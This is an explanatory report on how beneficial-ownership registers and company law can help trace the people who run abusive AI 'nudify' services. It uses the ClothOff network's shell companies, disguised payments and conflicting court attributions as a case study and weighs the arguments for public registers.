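# Tracing who really operates harmful AI services hidden behind shell companies

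## Owners, operators and shell companies

Some AI services exist mainly for abuse, and the people who run them can hide behind companies registered in several countries. A victim or a police officer can see the website, but usually can't see who decides what it does or who keeps the money. Many governments now require companies to disclose the individuals who own or control them, mainly to fight money laundering. These laws might also help to trace the people behind an abusive AI service. How much they help depends on how the law defines an owner and whether that owner is the person running the service.

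### Nudify services

A nudify service is a website, app or chat bot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. The user uploads a picture and needs no technical skill. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 such programs, which are built on freely available face-swapping models and deliver an image within minutes.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites that together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The busiest had over 9 million. These figures probably count some people more than once, and the survey also includes general face-swap and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, so not all 181 were built to serve abusers. Most sites make money by giving away a few images and then selling credits or subscriptions, typically at $10 to $20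 a month. One site claims to have paid over $2.6 million to affiliates, outsiders who earn a commission of up to 40% for bringing in customers. If the claim is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

Other AI services, such as voice-cloning tools sold for fraud, also cause harm for profit. Nudify services are the best documented of those that operate through companies, probably because they have to sell to the general public. They need search traffic, terms of service and a way to take payment, all of which leave traces that researchers can examine.

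### Companies and the names on their papers

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who set it up. It can open a bank account, sign a hosting contract and answer a lawsuit in its own name. Criminals exploit that separation, as described in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. The report defines a shell company as one with "no independent operations, significant assets, ongoing business activities, or employees". The term is also used more loosely for a company that does little except collect payments or hold a domain name for someone else's business. A front company does trade, and its ordinary business serves as the disguise.

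Few people need to learn company law to get a shell company, because formation agents set up companies for clients, file the papers and often supply an address. Some clients also want a nominee, someone who lends their name as director or shareholder while another person gives the orders. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* quotes FATF guidance that the person giving the orders has "a more substantive claim to control and/or ownership of the company". The arrangement may be a written contract with a professional firm or an informal understanding with a relative.

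The legal owner of a company is whoever holds the shares on paper, which could be a nominee or another company. The beneficial owner is the human being behind any such intermediaries. *Unmasking Control*, a guide from the International Monetary Fund (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), sets out FATF's definition, which covers the natural person or persons who ultimately own or control a customer, the person on whose behalf a transaction takes place, and anyone with ultimate effective control over a company or trust. The definition refers to a "customer" because the idea comes from the check that a bank makes before it opens an account.

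A beneficial owner need not hold any shares, because the definition covers people who "own or control" a company. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes control as the effective ability to impose one's will on a company's important decisions. It stresses that anyone looking for the beneficial owner should test for control at the same time as ownership, not only after the ownership test fails.

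### When 24% counts as control

Most ownership laws set a percentage threshold for owning a company, usually 25%. The method for calculating a stake matters a good deal when one company holds shares in another.

Suppose a person holds 60% of company A, and company A holds 40% of company B, which runs a nudify site. The person's indirect stake in B is 24% (0.60 × 0.40), just under the threshold. But with 60% of the votes in A, that person alone can decide how A uses its 40% of B.

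In Britain, a schedule to the Companies Act 2006, *References to people with significant control over a company*, provides that anyone with a majority stake in a legal entity indirectly holds the shares that entity holds. This person therefore counts as holding the full 40%, well above the threshold of "more than 25%" for significant control.

According to the UK government's *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), B's public entry names only A if A is a British company that must report its own controllers. A reader then has to look up A to find the person. If A is an unlisted foreign company, B must name the person directly.

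The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027, reaches the same result by a different method. It sets the threshold at 25% or more and starts by multiplying the stakes along the chain, but makes an exception for chains that mix ownership at one level with control at another. Under that exception, anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest in the company in question is a beneficial owner. A person who holds 60% of A, which holds 40% of B, has only 24% of B by multiplication. That person is still a beneficial owner of B, because 60% of A is above the control threshold of 50% plus one share and A's 40% of B is an ownership interest.

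Until that date the EU works from an older directive, and its method of counting is unsettled. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority which of three methods in use on the market was correct, and the authority's website still lists the question as under review. With A's holding in B fixed at 40%, the methods come out like this:

| Method | Person holds 60% of A | Person holds 50% of A |
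|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stakes and ask for more than 25% | 24%: missed | 20%: missed |
| Ask for more than 25% at each link | Caught | Caught |
| Ask for more than 25% of B and a majority of A | Caught | Missed |

The third method is closest to the British rule and the new EU rule. Under both rules, a person who holds exactly half of A still counts as controlling it if they can, for instance, appoint most of its board.

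Multiplying stakes, by whatever method, does not identify an owner when ownership is divided into small stakes. If five unconnected people each own 20% of a British company, all are below the threshold, and the company reports that it has no person with significant control unless one of them exercises control in some other way. An EU company will have to explain why it could not identify a beneficial owner and give details of its senior managers instead. The European Commission can lower the threshold for riskier kinds of company, normally to 15% or less, and must report by July 2030 on whether to lower it for all companies.

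### The operator may own nothing

The operator of an AI service is the person or group that runs it and decides what it does. In a small business, the operator and the beneficial owner are often the same person. But a developer could run a site for a wage or a private share of the takings without appearing in the company's papers.

Ownership laws cover some of these people. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026) explains a test that does not depend on shareholding. The accountancy firm Gerald Edelman's *PSC records for companies* gives the example of someone who is involved in a company's day-to-day management but is neither a director nor a shareholder. The new European Union rules also recognise control through informal agreements, family relationships and nominees.

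The US Corporate Transparency Act, as quoted in Open Ownership's *Guide to drafting effective legislation for beneficial ownership transparency*, excludes from its definition of a beneficial owner a person acting solely as an employee, whose control or benefit comes only from the job. A salaried technician could keep a nudify site running every day and fall outside that definition. The exclusion is reasonable in a law about money laundering, which aims to show whose money it is, but it is less helpful to a victim who wants to know who built and ran the tool.

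Resale also makes operators harder to trace, because the name on a service may belong to someone who sells access to another operator's software. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found resellers offering deepfake content or generation services through creator platforms such as Patreon. It also found a site that recruits "dealers" to accept customers' payments through personal accounts on apps like Venmo and Revolut. Anyone tracing a payment to that site would first reach a dealer, who may not know who owns the business.

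The same problem affects attempts to count the operators from the outside. Starting from 28 busy sites, the institute identified at least 12 groups of domains that shared the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. In three cases the terms of service confirmed that the same entity was behind different sites. Matching terms are good evidence of a common operator, but matching icons or hosting addresses are weaker evidence, because separate operators could rent the same ready-made software and unrelated customers of a large host can share an address. The institute is likely right that far fewer than 181 operators run the 181 sites, though the exact number is unknown.

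### Who may look at the register

An ownership register is a government database of companies' beneficial owners. Registers differ in who may consult them.

Britain's register of the people who control companies is the standard example of a public register, which anyone can view. The UK government's *Summary guidance for companies* (2025) says that failing to provide accurate information without a reasonable excuse can lead to up to two years in prison. The register shows each controller's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth, correspondence address and kind of control. Home addresses and exact dates of birth are hidden from the public but available to the authorities. People at serious risk of violence or intimidation can apply to have their whole entry hidden from the public.

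Under legitimate-interest access, only people who can show an accepted reason can use the register. According to Transparency International EU, the EU returned to this model in 2024, after its highest court had ruled against unrestricted public access.

An authorities-only register is open only to police, tax offices and similar bodies. Kenya keeps its general register closed to the public, but provides for publishing the owners of firms that win government contracts. The US law, as enacted, also reserved direct access for authorised government bodies. A closed register can meet the international standard, because under FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries should give their competent authorities adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners.

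If the register is public, the victim of a nudify site, her lawyer or a journalist can search for the company right away. If access requires a legitimate interest, one of them has to apply and qualify first. If only the authorities have access, the search has to wait until an official takes up the case.

### Five links from a website to a penalty

Even a perfect register provides only part of what is needed to trace an abusive website to a person and fine or imprison them. That process depends on five links, all of which must hold.

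1. **Website to company.** Someone has to establish which company stands behind the site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the domain owner's details hidden on 80% of the sites in its survey, and could identify only 14 corporate entities across the whole sample.

2. **Company to owner.** The company's country needs a register that the searcher can use and that contains the right name. None of those 14 entities had its registration in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership and governance. One of the busiest services had registrations in England, at a residential address in Norwich, and in Belize, while its terms of service invoked Estonian law. It also used one entity to collect customers' money and another to provide the service, so a payment record and the terms of service could point to different companies.

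3. **Owner to operator.** The person on the register has to be the one who runs the service, or has to lead to that person. In most of the cases that the FATF and Egmont Group examined, the beneficial owner combined layers of companies with professional intermediaries and third parties who exercised control on the owner's behalf.

4. **Operator to court.** A prosecutor or claimant must find the operator somewhere a court has authority. A civil claimant must usually also complete service of process, the formal delivery of court papers, which requires a real name and a way to reach its bearer.

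5. **Court to penalty.** A ruling has to cost the operator something. If the defendant never answers, the court may issue a default judgment for the claimant, but collecting on it takes assets within reach or the help of another country.

Ownership disclosure laws directly address the second link and, through their tests for control, part of the third. A claimant can sometimes skip both links and sue the company itself, but a shell company, almost by definition, has few assets to seize.

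The chance of failure also compounds across the links. If each of the five links held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are illustrative, and real failures are unlikely to be independent. An operator careful enough to hide a domain registration is probably also careful enough to use a nominee and keep money out of reach. The multiplication would then understate how many careless operators can be traced from end to end and overstate how many careful ones can.

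## What company registers revealed about the ClothOff network

ClothOff is one of the most popular nudify services. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reports that it had over 3 million users in November 2024. Journalists, a city government and a victim's lawyers have each tried to find out who runs it, and they have reached different conclusions.

The most detailed public account of the search for ClothOff's operators is *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, published in February 2024 by Bellingcat, a non-profit that investigates using publicly available records. Its researchers started with the websites, followed the company names and payment accounts they found there, and then turned to company registers.

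### Four brands that share a server and an account

Bellingcat examined the services ClothOff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes. Each brand had many near-identical sites whose addresses differed only in their endings, such as .vip, .io or .online. The researchers used DomainTools, a database of domain registrations, to list these addresses, then visited each one. The sites looked much the same across all four brands. Some Undress addresses forwarded visitors to ClothOff, and one site with "Nudify" in its address had an Undress banner.

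The researchers then looked up the sites' hosting history. Some shared servers with thousands of unrelated sites, but others were on dedicated servers, which normally serve a single customer. One dedicated server held 35 domains with names such as Clothoff, Undress and deepnudify. Most of them resolved (connected) to the server on the same two dates in 2023, so someone had probably set them up in batches.

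The best evidence connecting ClothOff and DrawNudes is a shared payment account. When the researchers chose to pay in cryptocurrency, both services sent them to the same account at the exchange Coinbase, under the name "ClothOffAI". Two businesses that merely rent the same software are unlikely to share an account for customer payments, unless the software supplier also handles payments for its clients.

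Bellingcat treats the dedicated servers as a clue that "the same entity" is behind all four brands, but elsewhere calls the network "loosely affiliated" and "decentralized". According to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, the plaintiff in a later New Jersey lawsuit alleges that several other nudify services use ClothOff's API, a connection that lets one program use another's software. If so, both descriptions could be partly right, because the brands could share a look, a server and an image generator and still have different operators.

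### Company names in the footers

Many of the sites listed a company at the bottom of the page. ClothOff listed BS Europe OÜ, DrawNudes listed GG Technology Ltd, and Undress and Nudify listed Itai Tech Ltd. But Google's cached copies of older pages showed that at least three older ClothOff sites had listed Itai Tech as their owner. The payment pages for the four brands used the same template. Three of them listed Golden Falcon FZCO as copyright holder, and the fourth listed GG Technology.

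Whoever runs a website can put any company's name in the footer and change it at any time. DrawNudes replaced the company named on its site with Sol Ecom Inc while Bellingcat was still investigating. Two of the Itai Tech footers gave a fake American address with a British postcode.

At least one connected site had false information in its footer. CSCase, a shop for video-game items, listed GG Technology as its contact and also displayed the name of the Cyprus affiliate of the accountancy firm Ernst & Young. Ernst & Young told Bellingcat that it had no relationship with CSCase or any of the other companies involved, and the name soon disappeared from the page.

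A blog about AI had published interviews with the "CEO" of ClothOff and the "Founder" of Undress, with portraits that appeared to be AI-generated. The blog's owner told Bellingcat that the two services had supplied the pictures and that his staff had conducted the interviews by email, without meeting the subjects. He conceded that one portrait looked AI-generated and took the ClothOff interview down. His staff had assumed that the services were credible because their websites claimed coverage in major newspapers, but Bellingcat found that these claims also appeared to be untrue.

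### Payments disguised as video-game purchases

Most mainstream payment firms ban the sale of non-consensual sexual images, so the network concealed what its customers were buying. ClothOff used "dealers", salespeople who answered customers in online chats at any hour. A dealer sent each customer to G2A, a large video game marketplace, to buy a particular game key (a code that unlocks a game) from a particular seller. To G2A, this looked like an ordinary game purchase. Once the customer had paid, ClothOff added "coins" to their account, which they could spend on fake nude images.

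ClothOff also accepted payment in "skins", custom graphics for game items, which players trade with one another. Customers transferred skins from their accounts on the gaming platform Steam through a trading site called Skinsback and received coins in return. On another marketplace, iGVault, a chat bot told customers to buy a "VIP Member" package from one seller, who made around 200 such sales in a week.

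Other payments went through front websites. A Nudify site took card payments through a page called GeneratePhotoAI.com, and a ClothOff dealer gave out a link to an online shop that looked like a computer repair business. The network also used a copy of an unrelated AI writing service, hosted on the dedicated server, to redirect payments. Several of the payment firms and platforms closed the accounts after Bellingcat contacted them.

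G2A accepts only verified businesses as sellers, and their profiles name a company, which gave investigators names to trace. BestGameSale, the seller a dealer had recommended, listed its company as Aurora Borealis Limited Liability Company, of Delaware. A second seller, Battlekeys_com, offered some of the same keys under identical titles and listed its company as Battlekeys Limited, of New Zealand. The evidence about Battlekeys is weaker because Bellingcat describes no case of a dealer sending a customer there. G2A suspended both accounts and said it was reporting them to the authorities.

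### What each register yielded

Bellingcat now had company names from seven jurisdictions. The table shows where each name came from and what the researchers learned by looking up the company.

| Register | Company | Where the name appeared | What the register yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Itai Tech Ltd | Undress and Nudify sites; older ClothOff sites | Founded August 2023. A sole owner's name, age and country of residence (Latvia). A virtual office in London |
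| United Kingdom | GG Technology Ltd | DrawNudes; one payment page; two gaming shops | Founded April 2022. The name, age and country of residence (Ukraine) of a sole owner and director. A virtual office in London from June 2022 |
| Estonia | BS Europe OÜ | ClothOff's main site | A filing from February 2016 with a sole owner's name. An address that matched the one on the site |
| New Zealand | Battlekeys Limited | A seller's profile on G2A | Founded 2017. Two shareholders as of 2023, one with 96 of the 100 shares |
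| Spain (Valencia) | Intelligence Blockchain Solution SL | Older pages of GGSel, a gaming shop | A sole director's name |
| Florida | Sol Ecom Inc | DrawNudes, after it changed its footer | Founded September 2021. A single owner's name. Addresses in Miami and later Los Angeles |
| Delaware | Aurora Borealis LLC | A seller's profile on G2A | No owner. A registered agent's business had set the company up |
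| United Arab Emirates (free zone) | Golden Falcon FZCO | Three payment pages | Nothing about who registered it |

These results differ in what they show about ownership. New Zealand's filings listed shareholders, who could be nominees, and the Spanish entry listed a director, who may not own any of the company. Bellingcat describes one person as Sol Ecom's single owner but does not say which document shows this.

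Comparing register entries from different countries also showed that the holder of the 96 shares in New Zealand and the sole director in Spain were the same person, an entrepreneur based in Valencia. No single register contained this link. Bellingcat also identifies the entrepreneur as chief executive of Aurora Borealis, the Delaware company, based on company websites and social media, because Delaware's register listed no name.

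### From a name to a person

Bellingcat's researchers used social media to match names on company registers to particular people. The British entry for Itai Tech listed a name, an age and a country. The researchers searched for the name on several networks, including the Russian site VK, allowing for different Latin spellings of a Cyrillic name. They found a woman from Latvia whose age matched, then located her other accounts through photographs she had reused. They found GG Technology's owner in much the same way.

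Identifying the owner of Sol Ecom, a Florida company, took an extra step. The researchers found an inactive company in the same person's name on Britain's public register, and its entry gave his date of birth and Ukrainian nationality. With that company's name, they could find his other businesses and the alternative spellings of his name that he used.

A published month and year of birth narrow the search considerably, even without the exact day. There are 600 combinations of month and year in a 50-year span, so a match on both a rare name and the month and year of birth is unlikely to be a coincidence. The same match on a common name would be much weaker evidence.

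LinkedIn profiles also supplied some of the links between companies. The Valencia entrepreneur described himself on his profile as a board member of GGSel, the gaming shop that had earlier named GG Technology as its owner. An employee of another of his companies listed Battlekeys as her current employer.

None of this shows who made the decisions at ClothOff. Bellingcat suggests that the Valencia entrepreneur "may be behind the network", and its evidence connects him to two sellers, one of which took payments for ClothOff. But someone who owned both sellers could be a middleman who handled payments for a fee, and G2A attributed such sales to "third-party agents". The entrepreneur and the owners of Itai Tech, GG Technology and Sol Ecom did not reply to Bellingcat's questions.

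Some of the owners may have been nominees. Bellingcat concludes that real people had "lent their names, and even their companies" to the services. Sol Ecom's owner had many other ventures, "at least on paper", from a concrete business to shops for pet toys. The owner could be an active small trader or someone whose name other people use, and the registers don't show which.

### BS Europe's denial

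The owner of BS Europe, the Estonian company named on ClothOff's main site, did not answer Bellingcat before publication but replied a year later, in February 2025. He said his company's name appeared on the site "without authorization" and he did not know how to get it removed. By his account, BS Europe had never owned the sites or their domains and had never taken money from their users. He called the people behind them scammers and said he had helped the Guardian identify them.

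Bellingcat had found that the address on ClothOff's site matched the one in BS Europe's filing. The register can't show whether BS Europe owned the site, though, because an impostor could have copied the company's details from Estonia's public register.

Other evidence makes the owner's denial plausible. At least one connected site falsely claimed a link to Ernst & Young. Bellingcat also reports no payment page, seller's profile or server that leads to BS Europe, whereas GG Technology's name appeared on a payment page and two gaming shops as well as on DrawNudes. But Bellingcat has published nothing that independently confirms the owner's account. The footer alone is too little evidence to tie him to ClothOff.

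### Conflicting answers about who owns ClothOff

The Guardian published its own investigation on 29 February 2024, two weeks after Bellingcat's. It led to Belarus. Indicator reports that the Guardian linked ClothOff to two siblings, neither of whom Bellingcat had found in company registers.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. The sites' names were blacked out in the public copy of the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) names Sol Ecom as the owner of one site. The city did not know the names of five other owners, so it sued them as "Doe #1" to "Doe #5". Doe #5's site had about 26.9 million visits in the first half of 2024.

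Seven months later, the San Francisco City Attorney filed the *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025), which left the site names visible. Its description of Clothoff.io repeats the earlier description of Doe #5's site almost word for word, including the slogan, sign-in options and list of payment methods. Doe #5's site was therefore almost certainly ClothOff, which the city now attributed to Sol Ecom.

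The city states outright that Sol Ecom owns and operates DrawNudes, but claims the same about ClothOff only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a claimant believes without knowing it first-hand. The complaint does not explain what changed the city's mind. The shared Coinbase account would be one reason to think that DrawNudes and ClothOff had the same owner. Another is that both sites show visitors the question "Have someone to undress?", according to the city's first complaint.

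The plaintiff in the New Jersey lawsuit gives a different account of who is behind ClothOff. She sued at 17, with help from a clinic at Yale Law School, over a fake nude that she says a classmate made with ClothOff from a photo of her at the beach. Indicator and New Jersey 101.5 report that she names AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company, as the one behind the service. She also names Alaiksandr Babichau and Dasha Babicheva of Minsk, the siblings from the Guardian's investigation, and alleges that they developed ClothOff and oversee its operations. ClothOff has said that it blocks attempts to make images of minors or of people who have not consented, but the statement Indicator quotes does not address who owns the business.

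| Date | Source of the attribution | Company or people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | Older ClothOff sites | Itai Tech Ltd, United Kingdom | Footers in cached copies |
| February 2024 | ClothOff's main site | BS Europe OÜ, Estonia | Footer; the owner denies any link |
| February 2024 | The Guardian | Two siblings in Belarus | Journalists' investigation |
| March 2025 | San Francisco City Attorney | Sol Ecom Inc, Florida | Court filing, "on information and belief" |
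| October 2025 | Plaintiff in New Jersey | AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd, British Virgin Islands, and the same siblings | Allegation in a court filing |

These answers may not all contradict one another. The business could have changed hands between 2024 and 2025, or it could use several companies at once, such as one to hold the domains and another to own the software. The siblings could also run the business through companies in other people's names.

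One later development counts slightly against Sol Ecom being the sole operator. In March 2025 the city reported that all of Sol Ecom's websites, which it said included Clothoff.io, appeared to have gone offline. But ClothOff was still available on the web and through a Telegram bot, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*, written after the New Jersey suit. Either Sol Ecom had kept the service running at other addresses, or someone else had kept it running.

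Another site's attribution changed, as ClothOff's did. The city's first complaint attributed the site to Itai OÜ, an Estonian company with a registered address in Serbia. The amended complaint describes the same site, Undressing.io, in the same words but attributes it to another Estonian company, CodeBionic Labs OÜ. The reason could be a sale, a change of name or a mistake in the first filing. CodeBionic Labs shares both its Tallinn addresses with Defirex OÜ, which the city sued over a different nudify site. Two companies at one address may have a common owner, or may only have hired the same formation agent.

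A trial, unlike a default judgment, could test some of these claims. In February 2026, San Francisco's city attorney told Mantzarlis in an interview that the city expected to win by default against Itai Tech (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

### How much the registers contributed

Bellingcat needed a company name before it could search any register, and it found those names in footers, cached pages and sellers' profiles. Once the researchers had a name, the open registers quickly gave them the names of individuals for companies in Britain, Estonia, New Zealand, Spain and Florida. The British entries also included personal details that let them find the right person.

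The registers were also of some use in court, more for suing companies than people. Itai Tech and Sol Ecom are both defendants in the San Francisco case, and the complaint gives Itai Tech's registered office, which had moved from London to Norwich since Bellingcat looked it up. None of the people Bellingcat found in registers is a defendant in San Francisco or, according to press accounts of the complaint there, in New Jersey.

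Several of the other sites may have had no company to look up. In *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), San Francisco's City Attorney said the city's amended complaint had identified the previously unknown owners. Matching the site descriptions in the two complaints indicates that Doe #5 is Sol Ecom and that the other four unknown owners are four individuals: two residents of Spain who ran their sites together, one resident of Illinois, and one resident of China who accounts for two of those four unknown owners. The city names no company for any of these individuals' sites. An ownership register doesn't help when the operator trades without a company, unless the operator owns another company that an investigator can connect to the site.

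The most important gaps in the registers concerned companies linked to payments. Golden Falcon was named on three of the four payment pages, but its free zone in the United Arab Emirates disclosed nothing about who had registered it. Aurora Borealis was behind the only G2A seller to which a ClothOff dealer is known to have sent customers, and Delaware's register did not name the company's owner. Of the companies with informative entries, Bellingcat had found all but GG Technology and Battlekeys only through website footers, which anyone can fake. Eight companies are too few to show that the operators deliberately chose secretive jurisdictions for payments. Still, investigators would probably have learned more from knowing who owned Golden Falcon and Aurora Borealis than from any of the entries they could read.

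## The case for public registers of company owners

Supporters of public registers want every country to publish the names of the owners of companies like Golden Falcon and Aurora Borealis, so that anyone can read them for free. The main groups calling for this are Open Ownership, a non-profit that advises governments on registers; Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption; and the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax abuse and financial secrecy.

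One argument for public registers is based on limited liability, the rule that the owners of a failed company usually lose only what they invested. Companies House (2025), the agency that keeps Britain's company register, describes this protection as given in exchange for sharing information about the company with other businesses and the public. Anyone who dislikes those terms can trade without a company and accept the personal risk.

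Tax Justice Network's *Beneficial ownership registration in 2022* (2022) adds that many governments that oppose general public access already allow it for some companies, such as mining firms and government contractors. But those companies receive public money or resources, which is a reason to disclose who owns them that doesn't apply to an ordinary shop.

### How a register works

The UK government says a British company generally has to investigate who controls it and report those people to Companies House. Someone who wants to hide their control of a company may therefore be the person who files its report.

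Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia set no percentage threshold for ownership and require registration of anyone who holds even one share, according to a 2023 review by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, and Transparency International. Five unconnected people who each own 20% of a company can stay off the British register, but all five would have to appear on the registers of these four countries.

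Registers in Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic and Denmark automatically check filings on arrival against other government databases, such as those for identity numbers and addresses. This is harder for foreign owners, who may not be in those databases. The two British companies in the ClothOff network listed owners living in Latvia and Ukraine, so there might have been no records to check them against. Britain has since begun to verify the identity of directors and controllers.

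Other checks come later. Banks, accountants and lawyers in the EU must report to the register if a client's entry differs from what they have learned about the client. In Austria, they first ask the client to correct the entry.

Besides prosecution, a registrar can annotate an entry, remove information or strike the company off. Companies House's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records such action against 157,679 companies, about 3% of the 5.48 million on the register. The agency also referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, and the High Court wound up five companies in the public interest. These figures cover all misuse of the register, including false addresses and sham accounts, so they don't show how often anyone is penalised for hiding an owner. In Slovakia, a company that fails to register its owners can lose its government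 contracts, but that wouldn't deter a nudify service, which has no such contracts.

### From one public register to more than 100 registers

Ukraine created the first public register of company owners in 2015, according to Open Ownership's *Beneficial ownership transparency and the United Nations Convention against Corruption*. Britain followed in 2016, the first G20 country to do so. Zambia, Ghana, Indonesia and Nigeria opened theirs between 2019 and 2023.

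A 2015 European Union directive first required member states to set up central registers of company owners. A 2018 directive required them to open the registers to the general public, as Transparency International's *404 beneficial owner not found* describes, but Finland never did. In November 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against general public access, and Austria and the Netherlands then closed their registers to the public.

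In the same year, FATF revised Recommendation 24, the part of its international standard that covers companies. According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022), the new version requires companies to hold accurate information about their owners. A public body must also hold this information in a register, unless the country has an "alternative mechanism" that gives authorities efficient access. Countries must add other sources where necessary, such as bank and stock exchange records. The revision also prohibits new bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper, and requires more transparency about nominees.

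Recommendation 24 now also covers some foreign companies. The Tax Justice Network's *Beneficial Ownership of Real Estate Around the World* (Knobel, Michel and colleagues, 2026) explains that countries must obtain ownership information for foreign companies that pose a money-laundering risk and have a sufficient link to the country. Each country decides what counts as a link. In principle, selling a service to the country's residents could count, which would cover a nudify company registered abroad.

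FATF did not settle whether the public should have access. Its consultation draft asked countries to "consider" public access, as Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* notes, but FATF's statement on the adopted text mentions access only for authorities. Alternatives to a register have had little practical effect so far, and in 2023 Open Ownership knew of no country with one of similar quality.

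By February 2026, 117 of the 141 jurisdictions that Knobel and colleagues assessed had laws requiring ownership registration, up from 103 in 2022 and 56 in 2018. Some of these laws cover only one type of entity, and the count includes the United States, which now exempts domestic companies. Having a law also doesn't guarantee a working register. Open Ownership's *Connecting ownership data*, from 2026, reports that more than 100 jurisdictions have established registers, compared with the group's figure of around 50 in 2023. That total includes registers that only authorities can read.

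### The argument in four premises

The practical case for public registers has four premises:

1. People who run abusive businesses need companies.
2. A duty to disclose the owner raises the cost of lying.
3. Foreign police, journalists and victims' lawyers can't wait for governments to answer each other's requests.
4. Many readers find errors that a single agency misses.

Operators need companies, and lying about who owns them has consequences. Both are reasons to have a register, public or not. The main reasons to make it public are that requests for information are slow and that outside readers find errors.

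### Abuse needs companies

According to Open Ownership, 70% of major corruption cases in recent decades involved companies or other legal entities that concealed their true owners. This figure includes only known cases, and it concerns corruption, where the sums are large and the money has to look legitimate.

The evidence on nudify services is more mixed. Several of the site owners whom San Francisco sued may have had no company, and a small operator can accept cryptocurrency without one. A company is more useful to an operator who wants to take card payments or sell on a marketplace like G2A that accepts only verified businesses. The premise therefore holds better for large commercial services than for one person with a website.

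### Disclosure makes lying more expensive

Where no law requires disclosure, an owner can stay hidden by saying nothing. Once companies must name their owners, someone who wants to stay hidden has to file a false statement, which is a crime in Britain, or pay a nominee, who could later talk to the police. Some people will probably decide that the secrecy is no longer worth it.

The usual example is the Scottish limited partnership, a type of business popular with money launderers. Britain exempted these partnerships when its register opened in 2016, then included them in June 2017. Open Ownership's *Making central beneficial ownership registers public* cites an analysis by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that new registrations in the last quarter of 2017 were 80% below their peak. Open Ownership acknowledges that this is a correlation. The peak also came at the end of 2015,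 a year and a half before the partnerships had to disclose their owners, so some of the fall may have happened before the rule changed.

*The End of Londongrad?*, by Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, provides better evidence. The researchers studied a 2022 law that made foreign companies with British property name their owners in a public register. They compared the change in purchases by companies from tax havens with the change for companies from elsewhere. A general property slump would affect both groups, so the comparison should largely cancel it out. Purchases by the tax-haven companies fell relative to the others, as one would expect if secrecy had been part of the attraction.

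It is harder to show that the people who left were criminals. Open Ownership's *Research Symposium Synthesis Report* describes a study that found less investment flowing into Europe from outside tax havens after disclosure rules came in. The researcher argued that the investors who stayed away may have been mainly legitimate. Unlike a buyer of a London house, an operator of a nudify service can also use a company in another country.

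### Official requests are slow

Police who need an owner's name from abroad usually have to send a request for mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure between governments. According to official evaluations collected by Open Ownership, Hong Kong could take a year to respond to a request, and Canadian investigators often failed to identify the owners of foreign entities, mainly because other countries didn't respond. Police also often have to show why they need the information, so they can't use a request to test a hunch.

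Domestic requests can be slow too. A tax official interviewed for Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership data use* described writing to a company or registrar, sending reminders and granting extensions, a process that "can easily take over three weeks". According to U4, police in Austria and the Netherlands had no special access to their national registers and used the public websites. When those countries closed the websites, it was unclear how their police would look up even basic ownership information.

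Governments can fix some of this without publishing anything. Under an arrangement with Britain, its overseas territories and crown dependencies supply ownership information within 24 hours. In one case, this information confirmed who owned a company with an expensive London property and helped investigators obtain Britain's first unexplained wealth order, which requires a person to explain how they paid for an asset. But such arrangements are rare. The World Bank's *The Global Hub for Beneficial Ownership Transparency*, published in 2026, finds no clear route for consistently fast exchange between countries.

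Even a perfect exchange of information between governments would not directly help a victim's lawyer or a journalist. The networks described in Open Ownership's *Tracing beneficial ownership networks across borders* are for law enforcement, judicial and investigative authorities. Speed is therefore a stronger argument for giving access to outsiders than to police, who could get the same benefit from better treaties.

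### Many readers find more errors

In 2018, Global Witness and DataKind UK analysed more than 10 million British company records and found thousands of suspicious filings. Some companies had listed a foreign company as their owner when it was not eligible to be listed, and others owned each other in a circle. According to Open Ownership, the government included several of the resulting recommendations in its proposed reforms. Officials could have done the same analysis, but because the register was public, outside groups could do it without waiting for them.

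Publishing ownership records corrects an error only if somebody reports it and the registrar acts. Open Ownership itself advises governments not to rely on the public as their only check. A computer program can find circular ownership in millions of records, but it can't tell a plausible false name from a true one. If a nudify service lists a nominee as its owner, the person most likely to notice is someone who already knows who runs the site.

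### Who reads the registers

Companies House (2025) counted 1.3 billion uses of free information on Britain's company register in 2015–16 and over 16.5 billion in 2023–24. The total had fallen to 14.6 billion by 2025–26. That is still about 460 uses every second, or 2,700 a year for each registered company, so most of them probably come from software that collects data in bulk. The figures cover all company information, not just ownership.

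Many people use the registers indirectly. Lakhani (2022), in *The use of beneficial ownership data by private entities*, surveyed firms that sell ownership data and found that they all took data from public registers. The banks, electronics manufacturers and mining companies in the survey most often got their data from such sellers. A payment firm that checks who owns a nudify service may therefore depend on public register data that it gets through a seller.

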